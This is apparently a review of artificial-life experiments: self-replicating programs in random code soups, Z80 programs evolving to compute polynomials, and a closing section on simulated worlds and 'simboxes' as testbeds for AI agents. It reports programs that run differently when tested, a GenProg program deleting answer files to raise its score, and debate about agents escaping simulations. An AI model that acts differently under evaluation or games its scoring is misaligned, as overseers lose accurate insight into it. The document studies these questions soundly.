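[[{.>]-]        ...        ]-]>.{[[
```

When this program comes first in a pair, it occupies bytes 0 to 63 of the joined tape and its neighbour occupies bytes 64 to 127. Both heads start at byte 0.

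| Step | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | `[` `[` | Byte 0 is not zero, so the machine enters both loops |
| 3 | `{` | Head B moves left from byte 0 and wraps around to byte 127 |
| 4 | `.` | Byte 0 goes to byte 127 |
| 5 | `>` | Head A moves to byte 1 |
| 6 | `]` | Byte 1 is not zero, so the inner loop repeats |
| 7–10 | `{` `.` `>` `]` | Byte 1 goes to byte 126 |
| 255–258 | `{` `.` `>` `]` | Byte 63 goes to byte 64, which completes the copy |

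Only the first eight characters run. The last eight become the first eight of the reversed copy. After the copy is complete, the loop keeps running until the machine reaches its limit of 8,192 characters. Head A moves on into the offspring and head B into the parent, so the program starts copying the offspring back over the parent. This changes nothing because the two are identical.

The outer loop keeps the program copying after head A reaches a zero, which would stop a copier with a single loop. The zero ends the inner loop, but the `-` command then changes the zero to 255, and the outer loop restarts the copying.

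Zeros were important in one run, which the researchers traced by tagging every byte with when and where it had entered the soup. Copy commands copied the tags along with the bytes. The first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355, where an epoch is one round of random pairings across the soup. It couldn't tolerate zeros. Zeros then spread, and a different family of replicators took over.

### Measuring a takeover

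In 2024 the team had no reliable way to test whether a given program was a replicator. They looked for takeovers instead, using a measure of the whole soup that they call *high-order entropy*:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − compressed size per byte

Both quantities are in bits. Shannon entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs. It is 8 if all 256 values are equally common and 0 if there is only one value. The exact definition of the second term uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the whole soup. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so the researchers used the size of the soup after ordinary file compression. In idealized cases, the measure works like this:

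| Contents of the soup | Shannon entropy | Compressed size | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes, all 256 values equally common | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Random bytes, only four values, equally common | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies of one program with four equally common values | 2 | near 0 | near 2 |
| Zeros only | 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Repeating the same long sequence raises the measure, but favouring certain bytes does not. The team used a threshold of 1 for one set of comparisons.

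The number of different tags provided a check on high-order entropy. A soup starts with about eight million, and without a takeover the number gradually falls to about three million. In the traced run, it dropped suddenly when high-order entropy rose. The amount of computation also jumps at a takeover. Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera) describes a run in which programs began to copy whole tapes after about 15 million interactions. Each interaction involved only a couple of operations at first, but thousands after the copying began.

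These measures can detect a replicator only after it has spread. If one appears and another program destroys it a few epochs later, high-order entropy barely changes.

### How often takeovers happen

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran the soup 1,000 times in each of four ways:

| Start | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random bytes, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
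| Random bytes, with mutation | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random bytes plus one working replicator, with mutation | 128 | 22% |

The mutation rate was 0.024%, or about one byte in 4,000. Higher rates made takeovers happen sooner, but turning mutation off while keeping the pairings random made little difference to how often takeovers happened.

A replicator present at the start of a 128-epoch run has enough time to spread. When any two programs can meet, its copies can roughly double each epoch, and 17 doublings are enough to fill a soup of 131,072 programs. On a grid where programs meet only near neighbours, replicators spread outwards more slowly, as a wave, and different kinds can coexist and compete.

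In the runs with an added replicator, most single replicators fail to take over. A replicator is second in its pair half the time, and the first program may then overwrite it before it runs. Mutation can also destroy it.

The team concluded from these comparisons that replicators arise "mostly due to self-modification and interaction among different programs", rather than from a lucky starting soup or mutation. Agüera y Arcas offered an explanation in his Nautilus essay *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024). Even a random soup contains short bits of code that sometimes produce more code. These bits multiply, and some may copy better when combined. He calls this symbiosis and considers it a far more important source of novelty than mutation.

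Takeovers might be more common in long runs than in short ones simply because long runs produce more programs, whatever the process. If every program takes part in each epoch, a run of 16,000 epochs gives about two billion opportunities for a program to become a replicator, compared with 131,072 programs in the starting soup. The runs without mutation show that interaction can produce replicators by itself, but the comparison between short and long runs doesn't show that interaction is a good way to find them. That would require comparing interaction with another way of producing the same number of programs.

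### From Forth to SUBLEQ

The same team tried several other languages, with very different results. Almost every soup that used a version of Forth had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Forth programs keep numbers on a stack, and an instruction can use the top number as an address. In this version, one instruction copies a byte from that address to the same place in the neighbouring program. When this instruction is the first byte of a program, it runs while the stack is still empty and copies itself to the first byte of the neighbour. About one random program in 256 starts with this one-byte replicator, so a soup of 131,072 programs would begin with about 512 copies. Replicators that copied whole programs soon developed from these.

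Whether replicators appeared depended on the arrangement of memory as well as the language. The researchers also tried a single tape of 65,536 bytes with no division into programs, where the computer starts running instructions at random places. The Forth version from the soups produced no replicators on this tape, even after they adapted it. A hand-written replicator did fill the tape when they added one. A different version of Forth produced replicators on the long tape, usually within about a minute, or 180 billion instructions.

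Replicators also arose with the instruction sets of two real processors from the 1970s. On a long tape, the Intel 8080 produced replicators made of two repeated bytes, 01 and C5. The processor reads 01 C5 01 as an instruction to load the bytes C5 and 01 into a register. The next byte, C5, is an instruction to write the register's contents to memory, which produces another copy of the pair.

For the Zilog Z80, the team put 16-byte programs on a grid. The Z80's stack starts at the end of memory, so the first program in a pair can write into its neighbour by pushing values onto the stack. Replicators that used the stack this way usually spread first, often as several coexisting kinds. Replicators that used the Z80's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory then tended to replace them. This suggests that selection favoured better copiers, although the paper did not measure contests between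 earlier and later types. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) added tasks to Z80 soups, and *Tapes Together Strong* (Niklasson, 2026) added a shared supply of energy.

No replicators emerged in SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one value from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. That instruction can perform any computation given enough memory, but the shortest replicator the team could write took 60 of a program's 64 bytes. They then designed a variant, RSUBLEQ4, in which a replicator fit in 25 bytes. In both languages, a replicator added by hand often took over quickly, but random soups stayed almost completely random even after billions of runs.

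If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, only one random program in 256²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, would replicate in RSUBLEQ4. The odds are better if some bytes can vary, but they could be many orders of magnitude better and still be tiny. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator is very important, but not the only factor, in whether replicators emerge.

This counterexample challenges the broader claim in *What Is Intelligence?* that life arises wherever there is computation, some randomness and enough time. SUBLEQ soups have computation and randomness, but the time required may be far too long to matter. Cotler and colleagues built an automaton of "non-talking heads" in which computation is possible but no amount of time would produce a replicator. The book also argues that replicators become common because they last, since copies survive when noise destroys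 any single program. That explains why a replicator spreads once it exists, but not how long the first one takes to appear. Audible's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation*, a podcast about this work, cautions that the language, tape length, pairing method and step limit all affect the outcome.

### Testing programs one at a time

Knierim and colleagues returned to the question after Vassilis Papadopoulos pointed out to them that random search finds replicators quickly. By then they had the direct test described at the start, which chains five runs. The number of runs has to be odd because some replicators, like the one above, copy themselves backwards. The left half of the tape in the fifth run holds the fourth copy, which has been reversed an even number of times, so it can be compared directly with the original.

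The test uses a threshold of 48, but any threshold from about 20 upwards gives similar results. It misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position, and groups whose members can copy one another but not themselves.

With this test, the researchers could record when the first replicator appeared, even if it never spread. They mainly used bff_selfmove, a dialect of BFF with one copy command instead of two, which also moves the reading head. Across 100 runs, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. This counts as five million programs tested, because each interaction can change two programs.

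They compared this with drawing complete programs at random, with no interaction between them. Each sampling figure below comes from a billion random programs:

| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million | – |
| Every byte value equally likely | 29 million | 6 times slower |
| Byte frequencies that the soup produces shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 3 times faster |
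| Half commands, half other bytes | 450,000 | 11 times faster |
| The same, but with the value 64 grouped with the commands | 94,000 | 53 times faster |

The value 64 helps because it makes the two heads more likely to start 64 positions apart, one at the beginning of each program, so that a copy lands in the right place. Knierim and colleagues say that this last method is about 25 times as efficient as the soup, but dividing the five million programs tested by 94,000 gives 53. They seem to have divided the number of interactions, 2.5 million, instead.

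When every byte value is equally likely, replicators are about as rare here as in Avida. By the information formula used for Avida, a rate of one in 29 million corresponds to getting about 3.1 of the 64 bytes exactly right. Changing the byte frequencies also has an effect similar to the one Adami and LaBar found, but they had to find replicators before choosing their frequencies, whereas "half commands" requires only a list of the language's commands.

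### When the same number of bytes change

Sampling a new program replaces all 64 bytes, while an interaction in the soup usually changes very few. In bff_selfmove, the share of bytes that change per interaction starts at about one in 100 and rises to about one in 50 before a takeover. To make a fairer comparison, Knierim and colleagues started with random programs, changed each byte with a fixed probability, tested every program, and repeated the process. The programs never interacted. These are the numbers of programs tested per replicator, in millions:

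| Chance that a byte changes | All values equally likely | Soup's frequencies | Half commands | Half commands or 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |

The soup needed 5 million, which made it at least 40 times as efficient as uniform mutation at comparable rates of change, and two to four times as efficient as mutation that used the soup's own byte frequencies. Mutation did better than the soup only with the two hand-designed sets of frequencies.

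These figures are consistent with the paper's main conclusion that "distributionally tuned" mutation is at least as powerful as interaction. A very simple choice of frequencies can beat interaction, so interaction is not an exceptionally good way to search for replicators. But the figures don't show that untuned mutation would do as well. An even fairer comparison might start the soup itself with half commands, but Knierim and colleagues don't report one.

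The same table supports part of the 2024 conclusion. The 2024 runs mutated about one byte in 4,000. Extrapolating the uniform column to that rate gives roughly one replicator per 20 billion programs, which is ten times as many programs as a run of 16,000 epochs would test. If the two dialects behave similarly in this respect, mutation alone probably didn't produce the replicators behind most of the 2024 takeovers.

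### How many replicators a fresh soup contains

The sampling result gives an estimate of how often a replicator is present before anything has run. A soup has 131,072 programs, and one random program in 29 million replicates, so the expected number is

131,072 / 29,000,000 ≈ 0.0045

or about one replicator in every 220 fresh soups. If 22% of these replicators took over, as in the runs with an added one, there would be about one early takeover per 1,000 soups. The 2024 experiments had three, which is close enough to be explained by chance.

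The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two papers use different dialects. In bff_selfmove, the first replicator takes 2.5 million interactions to appear, which is about 38 epochs in a soup of 131,072 programs. Roughly three replicators should therefore appear within 128 epochs. If each had a 22% chance of taking over, somewhat under half of the short runs in 2024 would have ended in a takeover, even allowing for replicators that appeared too late to spread, but only 0.3% did.

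Replicators may be much harder to find in the 2024 dialect, where a copier needs separate commands to copy a byte and to move the reading head. Newly formed replicators may also be more fragile than the one the researchers added, which came from a soup where it had already replicated successfully. In either case, the estimate of one in 220 applies only to the 2026 dialect. Sampling random programs in the 2024 dialect with the new test would show how many replicators those soups contained at the start.

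### Blocking mergers

In a talk at the 2025 conference on artificial life, Agüera y Arcas had also presented what looked like direct evidence that replicators form by combining simpler copiers. The experiment tracked the ancestry of copied code. According to Stellar Moments' *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2026), an online summary of the talk, the computer cancelled any interaction that would produce code with an ancestry more than about 24 levels deep. It cancelled only about one interaction in 1,000, but no takeover occurred. He took this to mean that complex replicators need a long history of mergers.

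Knierim and colleagues repeated this kind of test with their replicator detector. They define a *merger* as the copying of two or more adjacent bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Suppose bytes X and Y are adjacent and a program copies them together. That is a merger with two parents. If the copy lands next to a third byte, Z, and another program copies XYZ, that is a second merger, one level deeper and with three parents. The *depth* of a merger is its level in this tree of ancestry, and its *width* is its number of different parents.

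The researchers set a limit on either depth or width. They cancelled any interaction that would exceed it and returned both programs to the soup unchanged. Even with a limit of two, replicators appeared only somewhat more slowly. The strictest limits prevented all copying, so programs could change only by raising or lowering individual bytes. Even then, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

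The limits did prevent takeovers. This may be because a new replicator's first copy usually counts as a large merger, since it copies together many bytes that have never been copied together before. A limit can therefore cancel the interaction before the replicator has any offspring. The detector still finds the replicator because it tests each program outside the soup, where no limit applies.

The earlier experiment measured takeovers, but its conclusion was about how replicators originate. The new experiment separates the two. Replicators can appear without interaction between programs and without a history of mergers, but a takeover requires interaction because a replicator has to write its copies over other programs.

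This also narrows the scope of a mathematical model from the same talk. Agüera y Arcas combined equations for competing populations, which can't produce new species, with equations for particles that stick together, as when gelatine sets. The combined model isn't needed to explain the first replicator, but it might still describe how a takeover unfolds or how replicators later grow more complex by merging.

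Knierim and colleagues still believe that biological evolution makes powerful use of recombination, in which organisms exchange or combine genetic material. They no longer think that the interaction of programs in BFF models recombination effectively, and they describe finding a good computational version as an open problem.

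## Replicators that must also pass a test, 2026

The replicators that arise in random program soups usually only copy themselves. In July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson, Randazzo and colleagues reported an experiment that gave such programs a second task, evaluating a polynomial, in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. The programs started as random bytes, so copying and arithmetic both had to arise during the run, and both had to fit in the same 32 bytes.

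### The test and the interaction

The world is a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells with one program in each, or 524,288 programs. The programs are in machine code for the Z80, a processor also used in the 2024 soups. The researchers divided the grid into 32 square niches of 16,384 programs and assigned each niche a polynomial. Eighteen were linear, such as *n* + 1 or 7*n* + 3, ten were quadratic and four were cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to multiply by repeated addition.

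In each epoch, every program has a one in 64 chance that a random byte replaces one of its bytes. The computer then pairs programs, usually with a direct neighbour, and does the following for each pair:

1. It tests the first program alone. The program goes in the first half of a 64-byte memory, and the second half is all zeros. The input *n*, a whole number from 0 to 15, goes in register D, a one-byte store inside the processor. The program runs for up to 512 steps, and the computer reads the answer from register E.
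2. It repeats this for three different inputs. If all three answers are right, the program passes and its chance of interacting rises from 0.3 to 1, less a penalty for running time. Answers wrap around at 256 because a register holds one byte.
3. If the interaction goes ahead, the computer puts the second program in the second half of the memory, sets register D to zero and runs the pair as in the earlier soups.

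Passing the test lets a program run more often but doesn't copy it, so a program that calculates correctly but can't write itself over its partner leaves no more offspring than before. A replicator that fails the test still copies itself, but one that passes gets up to 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as many chances to do so. Passing doesn't protect a program that comes second in a pair, since the first program can still overwrite it.

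Each test uses only three of the 16 inputs, so a program that is wrong for just one input still passes 13 times out of 16. In their results, the researchers therefore count a niche as solved only if at least 10% of its programs are right for all 16 inputs. Each run lasted a million epochs.

### Copiers that leave room for arithmetic

The first replicators to spread were of a type the paper calls Load–Push. The most familiar version repeats the byte pair 01 C5, like the Intel 8080 replicators described earlier. Four bytes of this code write only two bytes, so the replicator fills the whole tape with 16 copies of the pair. As Load–Push spread, it displaced programs that had solved their tasks.

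Replicators built on the instruction LDIR then took over. LDIR copies one byte from a source address to a destination address, moves both addresses forward, lowers a counter by one, and repeats until the counter reaches zero. The source address already points to the start of the program when a run begins. A replicator therefore needs only four specific bytes, two to set the destination and two for LDIR, and the other 28 can hold anything.

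LDIR also copies those other bytes without interpreting them, as von Neumann's constructor copied its tape. Load–Push mostly writes its own pattern, so if useful arithmetic appeared in a Load–Push program, the program's offspring would probably not inherit it.

This program from one of the runs calculates *n* + 1:

| Bytes | Effect |
|---|---|
| `E0` | A conditional return that does nothing here |
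| `5E` | Loads the program's first byte, E0, as the destination |
| `0E 09` | Sets the counter to 9 |
| `ED B0` | LDIR copies the first nine bytes to the partner |
| `14` | Adds 1 to register D, which holds *n* |
| `5A` | Puts the result in register E |
| `76` | HALT stops the program |

E0 is 224 in decimal. Addresses wrap around every 64 bytes, so address 224 is the same as address 32, the start of the partner's half. The first byte therefore serves as both an instruction and an address. If the counter started at zero, LDIR would treat it as 65,536 and use up all 512 steps before the program reached its arithmetic.

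To see how the test affected this succession, the researchers ran 100 simulations with it and 100 without. The test made compact copiers emerge sooner, but the succession doesn't depend on it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already seen block-copying programs replace stack-based ones in Z80 soups without any task. The researchers counted replicators by searching for known byte sequences, rather than by testing for copying as Knierim and colleagues did. The counts can therefore include programs that contain LDIR but don't replicate, and miss replicators that work in some other way. However, the known families added up to nearly the whole population.

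LDIR replicators are more robust to mutation than Load–Push replicators, an advantage that doesn't depend on the task. The researchers mutated one byte of a replicator, let it run next to an empty partner, and repeated this up to eight times. They then checked whether it still made an exact copy. LDIR replicators survived significantly more often. Much of the difference comes from the size of the copying code. A random mutation has a 28 in 32 chance of missing the four bytes of an LDIR copier, so the chance that eight in a row miss is (28/32)⁸, or about 34%. A Load–Push replicator has no spare bytes for a mutation to hit.

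The researchers also disabled LDIR and its close relatives, leaving only LDD, which copies one byte and moves both addresses backwards, so a program has to build its own loop around it. Compact copiers still evolved. The version used in the robustness tests takes 11 bytes, leaving 21 for other work, and was less robust than LDIR but more robust than Load–Push. The move to compact copying therefore didn't depend on an instruction that copies a whole block, although it still relied on one that copies a byte and updates both addresses.

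### A penalty for running time

A program that passes the test does not always interact. Its chance is

*p* = 1 − *Ck*/*B*

where *k* is the average number of steps it ran in the three tests, *B* is the limit of 512 steps, and *C* sets the strength of the penalty. The usual value of *C* was 0.3. Programs that fail keep their 0.3 chance however long they run. Here are the values for three evolved programs and for a program that gives right answers but never stops:

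| Program | Steps *k* | *p* if *C* = 0.3 | *p* if *C* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* + 1, shown above | 15 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| *n*² | about 26 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| 2*n* | 55 | 0.968 | 0.925 |
| Never stops | 512 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

For the first program, the calculation is 1 − 0.3 × 15/512 = 0.991. At the strongest penalty, a correct program that never stops does no better than one that fails. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a HALT instruction at all, and saving a few more steps adds little.

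The researchers ran 100 simulations at each of eight penalty levels from 0 to 0.7. Programs ran for fewer steps when the penalty was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (0 means no consistent trend, and −1 means one quantity always falls as the other rises). In evolved solvers, HALT typically comes straight after the instruction that moves the answer into register E.

### Halting only in the test

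Some programs halted during the test but kept running during interactions. In the test, register D holds the input, which is non-zero for 15 of the 16 possible values, but in an interaction D is always zero. A program with a conditional jump on D can therefore reach HALT in the test and skip it during interactions.

This was always a minority strategy, but it became more common as the penalty rose. The rank correlation across the 800 simulations was 0.21, which is very unlikely to be chance but is weak, so the strength of the penalty explains little of the variation between runs.

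A related trick is easier to follow because the paper lists the code. Copying is pointless in a test, since the computer discards whatever the program writes in the second half of memory, but every step of it counts towards the penalty. The *n*² program in the table copies itself only when D is zero. It does so with four bytes that the processor can read in two ways:

```
bytes 3 to 6      ED 4B ED B0

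read from ED      one long instruction that loads a number
read from 4B      4B sets the counter, then ED B0 (LDIR) copies
```

The processor always reaches these bytes from the left and executes the long instruction, which copies nothing. The program then calculates a value equal to D. If the value is not zero, the program calculates *n*². If it is zero, the program jumps back to the second of the four bytes, and the same code now makes a copy. At the usual penalty, skipping 32 steps of copying raises *p* by 0.3 × 32/512, or about two percentage points. Selection can favour such a small difference because it recurs at every test.

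Programs could use register D to distinguish a test from an interaction, because the designers put the test input there and cleared the register for interactions. Putting a random number in D during interactions would have removed this cue, but a second would have remained, because the partner's half of memory is all zeros in the test and holds a program in an interaction. When the researchers measured halting, they kept the partner's half empty in both conditions and changed only D, so their figures can't show whether any program used the second cue.

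Conditional halting isn't evidence of deception, because the test checks whether a program calculates its polynomial, and these programs do. A Z80 program that stops early or skips a useless copy hides nothing about its answers, whereas Avida's organisms passed a test of replication rate by concealing how fast they replicated. The Z80 program's step count in the test is a poor guide to how long it runs in interactions, but the penalty was meant to apply only to the test. As in Avida, a fixed instruction whose effect depends on an input is enough to make behavior differ in the test, and here selection preserves that instruction if it saves steps.

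### Moving between niches

In most runs, a program's partner had a 5% chance of coming from anywhere on the grid instead of from nearby. A replicator paired with a distant program could copy itself into a niche with a different task. Solutions to easy tasks could therefore spread to niches with harder tasks and serve as starting points there.

The researchers compared this 5% migration rate with 0% and 50%, using 200 runs of each. Without migration, no niche solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. Across all 40,000 possible pairings of a 5% run with a 0% run, the 5% run solved more tasks in every pair but one, which was a tie. The 5% rate also did better than 50%, solving more tasks in about 83% of pairs, counting ties as half. Heavy migration presumably brings in so many programs adapted to other tasks that a niche can't build up its own solution.

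The runs without migration might have failed because their populations were too small, so the researchers also gave each task a whole grid to itself. This gave each task 32 times as many programs, 524,288 instead of 16,384. These populations still solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest.

Cicala and colleagues conclude that aiming directly at a difficult target is "fundamentally insufficient" in this world. Similarly, EQU never evolved in Avida without rewards for simpler functions. But "fundamentally" is too strong a word for runs of a million epochs on one family of tasks. The researchers also tried giving partial credit for answers that were numerically close, which made no significant difference. This was weak help, because their formula made being exactly right much less of an advantage. A program that halted quickly and gave random answers would interact about 65%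 of the time on average, compared with 30% under the ordinary rule. Numerical closeness may also be a poor measure of how close the code is to a solution.

To see which tasks had served as stepping stones, the researchers labelled each lineage with the last solved niche it had come from, and combined the results of 2,000 runs. Solutions to particular tasks tended to descend from solutions to particular easier ones. The researchers picked out one common route and used it as a curriculum, training the whole grid on one task at a time. They compared it with a simple sequence of their own:

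| Source of the sequence | Tasks in order |
|---|---|
| Ancestry | 2*n*, *n*² + *n*, 2*n*² + *n*, *n*³ + *n*² + *n*, *n*³ + *n*² + *n* + 3 |
| People | *n*, *n*², *n*³, *n*³ + *n*, *n*³ + *n*² + *n*, *n*³ + *n*² + *n* + 3 |

The sequence based on ancestry did better on quadratic and cubic tasks. Calculating *n*² can take more code than calculating *n*² + *n*, even though *n*² looks simpler to a person. In a version of the experiment with built-in copying, one evolved program calculated *n*² + *n* in eight bytes by adding up *n* + 1 copies of *n*. The corresponding program for *n*² did the same and then subtracted *n*, which took a ninth byte.

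This is good evidence that the niches provided useful stepping stones that the researchers had not anticipated. It doesn't show that human-designed curricula fail in general, because the researchers tried only one, and the better sequence came from populations that had already solved the tasks.

### When the system does the copying

If the aim were only to solve polynomials, it would have been better not to make programs copy themselves. In the version with built-in copying, the computer replaced the second program with an exact copy of the first whenever an interaction went ahead. Programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and copying introduced no errors. The researchers ran each version 2,000 times:

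| Tasks | Solved with evolved copying | Solved with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | most runs | most runs |
| 10 quadratic | about 50–60% of runs | over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% of runs | 21.0–30.8% of runs |

Copying code takes up space that harder tasks need. The program for *n* + 1 shown above takes nine bytes with its copier, while the same task takes three without one. Cicala and colleagues report one advantage of evolved copying, which is that lineages reached their solutions through a wider range of earlier tasks. They suggest this happens because the method of copying can change along with the arithmetic. This variety may be useful for studying evolution, but it didn't make the populations better at the tasks.

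### What fits in 32 bytes

The researchers name the 32-byte limit as a ceiling on how complex a solution can become. It turned out to be higher than the cubic tasks suggest. In an extended run with 64 niches and polynomials up to the sixth degree, a program evolved that calculates *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* exactly, apart from the usual wrapping at 256. It starts with *n* and multiplies by *n* five times, adding 1 after the third and fourth multiplications. For *n* = 2, this gives

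2 → 4 → 8 → 17 → 35 → 70

and 2⁶ + 2² + 2 is indeed 70. Programmers call this Horner's method. It saves space because the program never has to store the separate powers of *n*.

Changing one byte of this program makes it multiply 13 times and evaluate a polynomial of degree 14. This looks like a weak form of retargetability. The byte has only 255 other possible values, so changing it can produce at most 255 other polynomials, and nobody has shown that these include any particular polynomial an experimenter might want.

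All the tasks belong to one class, and the researchers leave broader ones for later work. The experiment also doesn't supply the computational model of recombination that Knierim and colleagues were looking for. Programs could mix their code when they interacted, but most of the dominant replicators that Cicala and colleagues inspected simply copied themselves.

The experiment also produced no known inner optimizer. Its evolved programs contain loops and conditional jumps, but they don't compare alternatives, learn from errors or adjust their behavior towards a goal. The program for *n*² has two fixed routines and a jump that selects between them according to register D. If the researchers changed its niche's polynomial to *n*² + 1, the program would keep calculating *n*² and failing the test until a mutation in a descendant happened to add the 1.

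## What this means for using such worlds as testbeds

A simulated world is an attractive place to study agents that might be dangerous elsewhere, because people can stop it, rerun it and record everything in it. Calling such a testbed "safe" can mean that nothing inside it can affect the host machine or the people outside, or that what people learn inside it will hold outside. A well-contained world can still produce findings that don't hold outside it. The Z80 soup with polynomial tests was well contained, for example, but a program's running time in the test was a poor guide to its running time in the same soup a moment later.

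### Code that a real machine never runs

Before he built Tierra, Thomas Ray planned to let programs written in real machine code live in the memory of an isolated personal computer labeled "containment facility". *The Virtual Computer* (Ray, 1995) explains why he came to think the plan was unwise. Evolving real machine code might produce a virus or worm that would be hard to eradicate because its code would keep changing. It would also tie the experiment to hardware that would soon be obsolete, and the code might be too brittle to evolve much.

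Tierra's processor exists only as software. The host computer reads a Tierran program as a list of numbers, looks up what each number means and updates the simulated memory, so the real processor never runs the program itself. Interpreting every instruction this way makes the program run more slowly. Ray writes in *Containment* (1995) that on any real machine these organisms are "nothing but data", no more likely to work there than spreadsheet figures are to start copying themselves.

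Ray extended the argument to a planned version of Tierra in which organisms would move between computers on the internet. When an organism ran a communication instruction, the simulation software would send the organism's data to another copy of Tierra, through a channel that only copies of Tierra shared. The software handling the real network would stay fixed while the organisms evolved. Ray compared this to email, where the mail program treats messages only as data, even though unpredictable and sometimes malicious people write them. He also planned hard limits on how much each organism could send.

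Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the plan. Nobody in the discussions thought organisms would escape, and Shimomura was more concerned about people breaking in. Someone might release an organism that competed well while also doing outside work, such as cracking codes, and so turn the network into a free computer. Ray replied that selection would remove the extra work because it slowed the organism down. But everyone agreed that an attacker could succeed by flooding the network with such organisms from fake machines.

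Ray's argument depends on the simulator having no flaw that lets an organism's data alter the host. Email has the same weakness, since a message is harmless only if the program that reads it handles it properly. Evolution does exploit simulator bugs, but the ones that Sims's jumping creatures and Feldt's aircraft brakes exploited increased height or score inside the simulation. Reaching the host would usually bring an organism no extra copies, and a random change to the host's memory would probably crash the run and end every lineage in it, so selection would rarely favor steps toward altering the host.

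Accounts of these experiments, from Barricelli's numbers to the soups of 2026, describe no evolved program leaving the virtual machine that ran it. The closest case is the GenProg program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, but GenProg's programs ran as ordinary software with access to real files, not in a virtual machine. Deleting the files raised the program's score, so selection favoured an action on the host. A contained world should therefore keep its scoring code and records where individuals can't write to them.

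In the recent soups, replicators arose from random code for real processors, which weakens Ray's point about brittleness. Fragile code is therefore not a dependable safeguard. These experiments contain the programs by running each one in a small simulated memory.

### Raising agents without knowledge of our world

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes restricting what an agent can know, in addition to restricting what it can do, as a virtual machine does. A "simbox", or simulation sandbox, is a simulated society in which AI agents grow up, learn and compete. The aim is to find out which designs produce capable and altruistic agents before anyone trains agents of those designs on knowledge of the real world.

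Agents would normally be born and die inside the simbox. They would have no concepts such as "computation" or "simulation", and their world would have magic in place of advanced technology. Magic could pose the same sorts of puzzles and dangers as technology, including the equivalent of nuclear weapons. Human judges would score the agents' behaviour, but the agents wouldn't know this and would never receive the scores. For an agent that seemed risky, the scores might be the only thing to leave the simulation.

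The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might resemble Minecraft or a full virtual reality. In one proposed final test, an agent has gained enough power to decide the fate of its world. It can sacrifice its own life to bring back all the other agents and empower them permanently, or keep power for itself and leave them worse off.

Cannell worries more that agents will invent religion than that they will discover the simulation. If agents believed that life was a test followed by reward or punishment, even selfish ones would have a reason to behave well, and the judges couldn't tell them from altruists. Reading the agents' minds at every important decision might take too many resources. Cannell therefore suggests worlds without such beliefs, or with a divine judge who cares about something unrelated to altruism.

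Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, objects that keeping agents ignorant helps contain them but makes the tests less valid. The same training method might produce altruistic agents in a world without computers and dangerous ones in a world with them. Researchers can't test this safely, because the simbox is meant to exclude agents that understand computation. Byrnes still calls simbox testing "an excellent idea" as an extra layer of protection. In Byrnes's view, it would be most useful to researchers who already had a theory of why their agents should be safe and could design tests around the ways that theory might fail.

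Cannell replies that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 grew up in very different worlds, apparently without much effect on human alignment. This is a fair example of one design working despite different upbringings. But people in neither period could copy themselves or rewrite their own minds, two of the possibilities an agent would discover by learning about computers. The Lenia creatures coped with unfamiliar moving obstacles but not with strong noise, which is a small reason not to assume that robustness to one change carries over to another.

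Another objection is that simboxes would be too expensive. Cannell estimates that if finding a good design takes *N* training runs, simboxes add only one more, since all the experiments can take place inside and only the final run outside. But one reader pointed out that current AI systems learn quickly because people have already written so much for them to learn from. A simbox has to withhold most of that text, so its inhabitants might have to produce a civilization's worth of experience themselves. Cannell answered that an agent might need only about 20 years of experience, which many copies could gather in parallel, and that historical or fantasy worlds are cheap to make.

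*Blog post review* (2022), a response to Cannell's essay, also doubts that there would be enough computing power. A village of simulated people might reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but researchers would need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. If a world appeared to offer vast resources, an agent that tried to use them would run into the limits of the simulation. The reviewer is fairly confident that researchers could prevent an escape if that were their top priority, and moderately worried about what would happen if they traded it off against other goals.

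These estimates are based on argument, because nobody in the exchange had built a simbox with agents like those Cannell describes. Much simpler neural agents have since evolved in simulated worlds.

### Neural agents without a set reward

In *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), the agents are neural networks that live on a map where food grows at different rates. They need energy to act, and they can eat, move, send messages, alter the land and reproduce. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. As in Tierra, the experimenters set no fitness function, but agents that gather more energy can leave more offspring.

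The world also contains robots that agents can program by sending them messages. Lu and colleagues use hand-built examples to show that robots can patrol, carry agents or make land more fertile. A row of robots can run Rule 110, so with enough space robots could compute anything computable. But these examples show only what the robots could do if someone programmed them well.

The agents evolved simpler behaviour. In a run of 65,536 steps with 128 agents and 32 robots on one graphics processor (GPU), the agents formed diagonal strips of productive land and travelled along them. Robots moved along the same strips and helped raise food production. The strips later collapsed, and the population's energy use fell. Runs with too few agents produced no such patterns, and Lu and colleagues say that results can "vary wildly" with the starting conditions.

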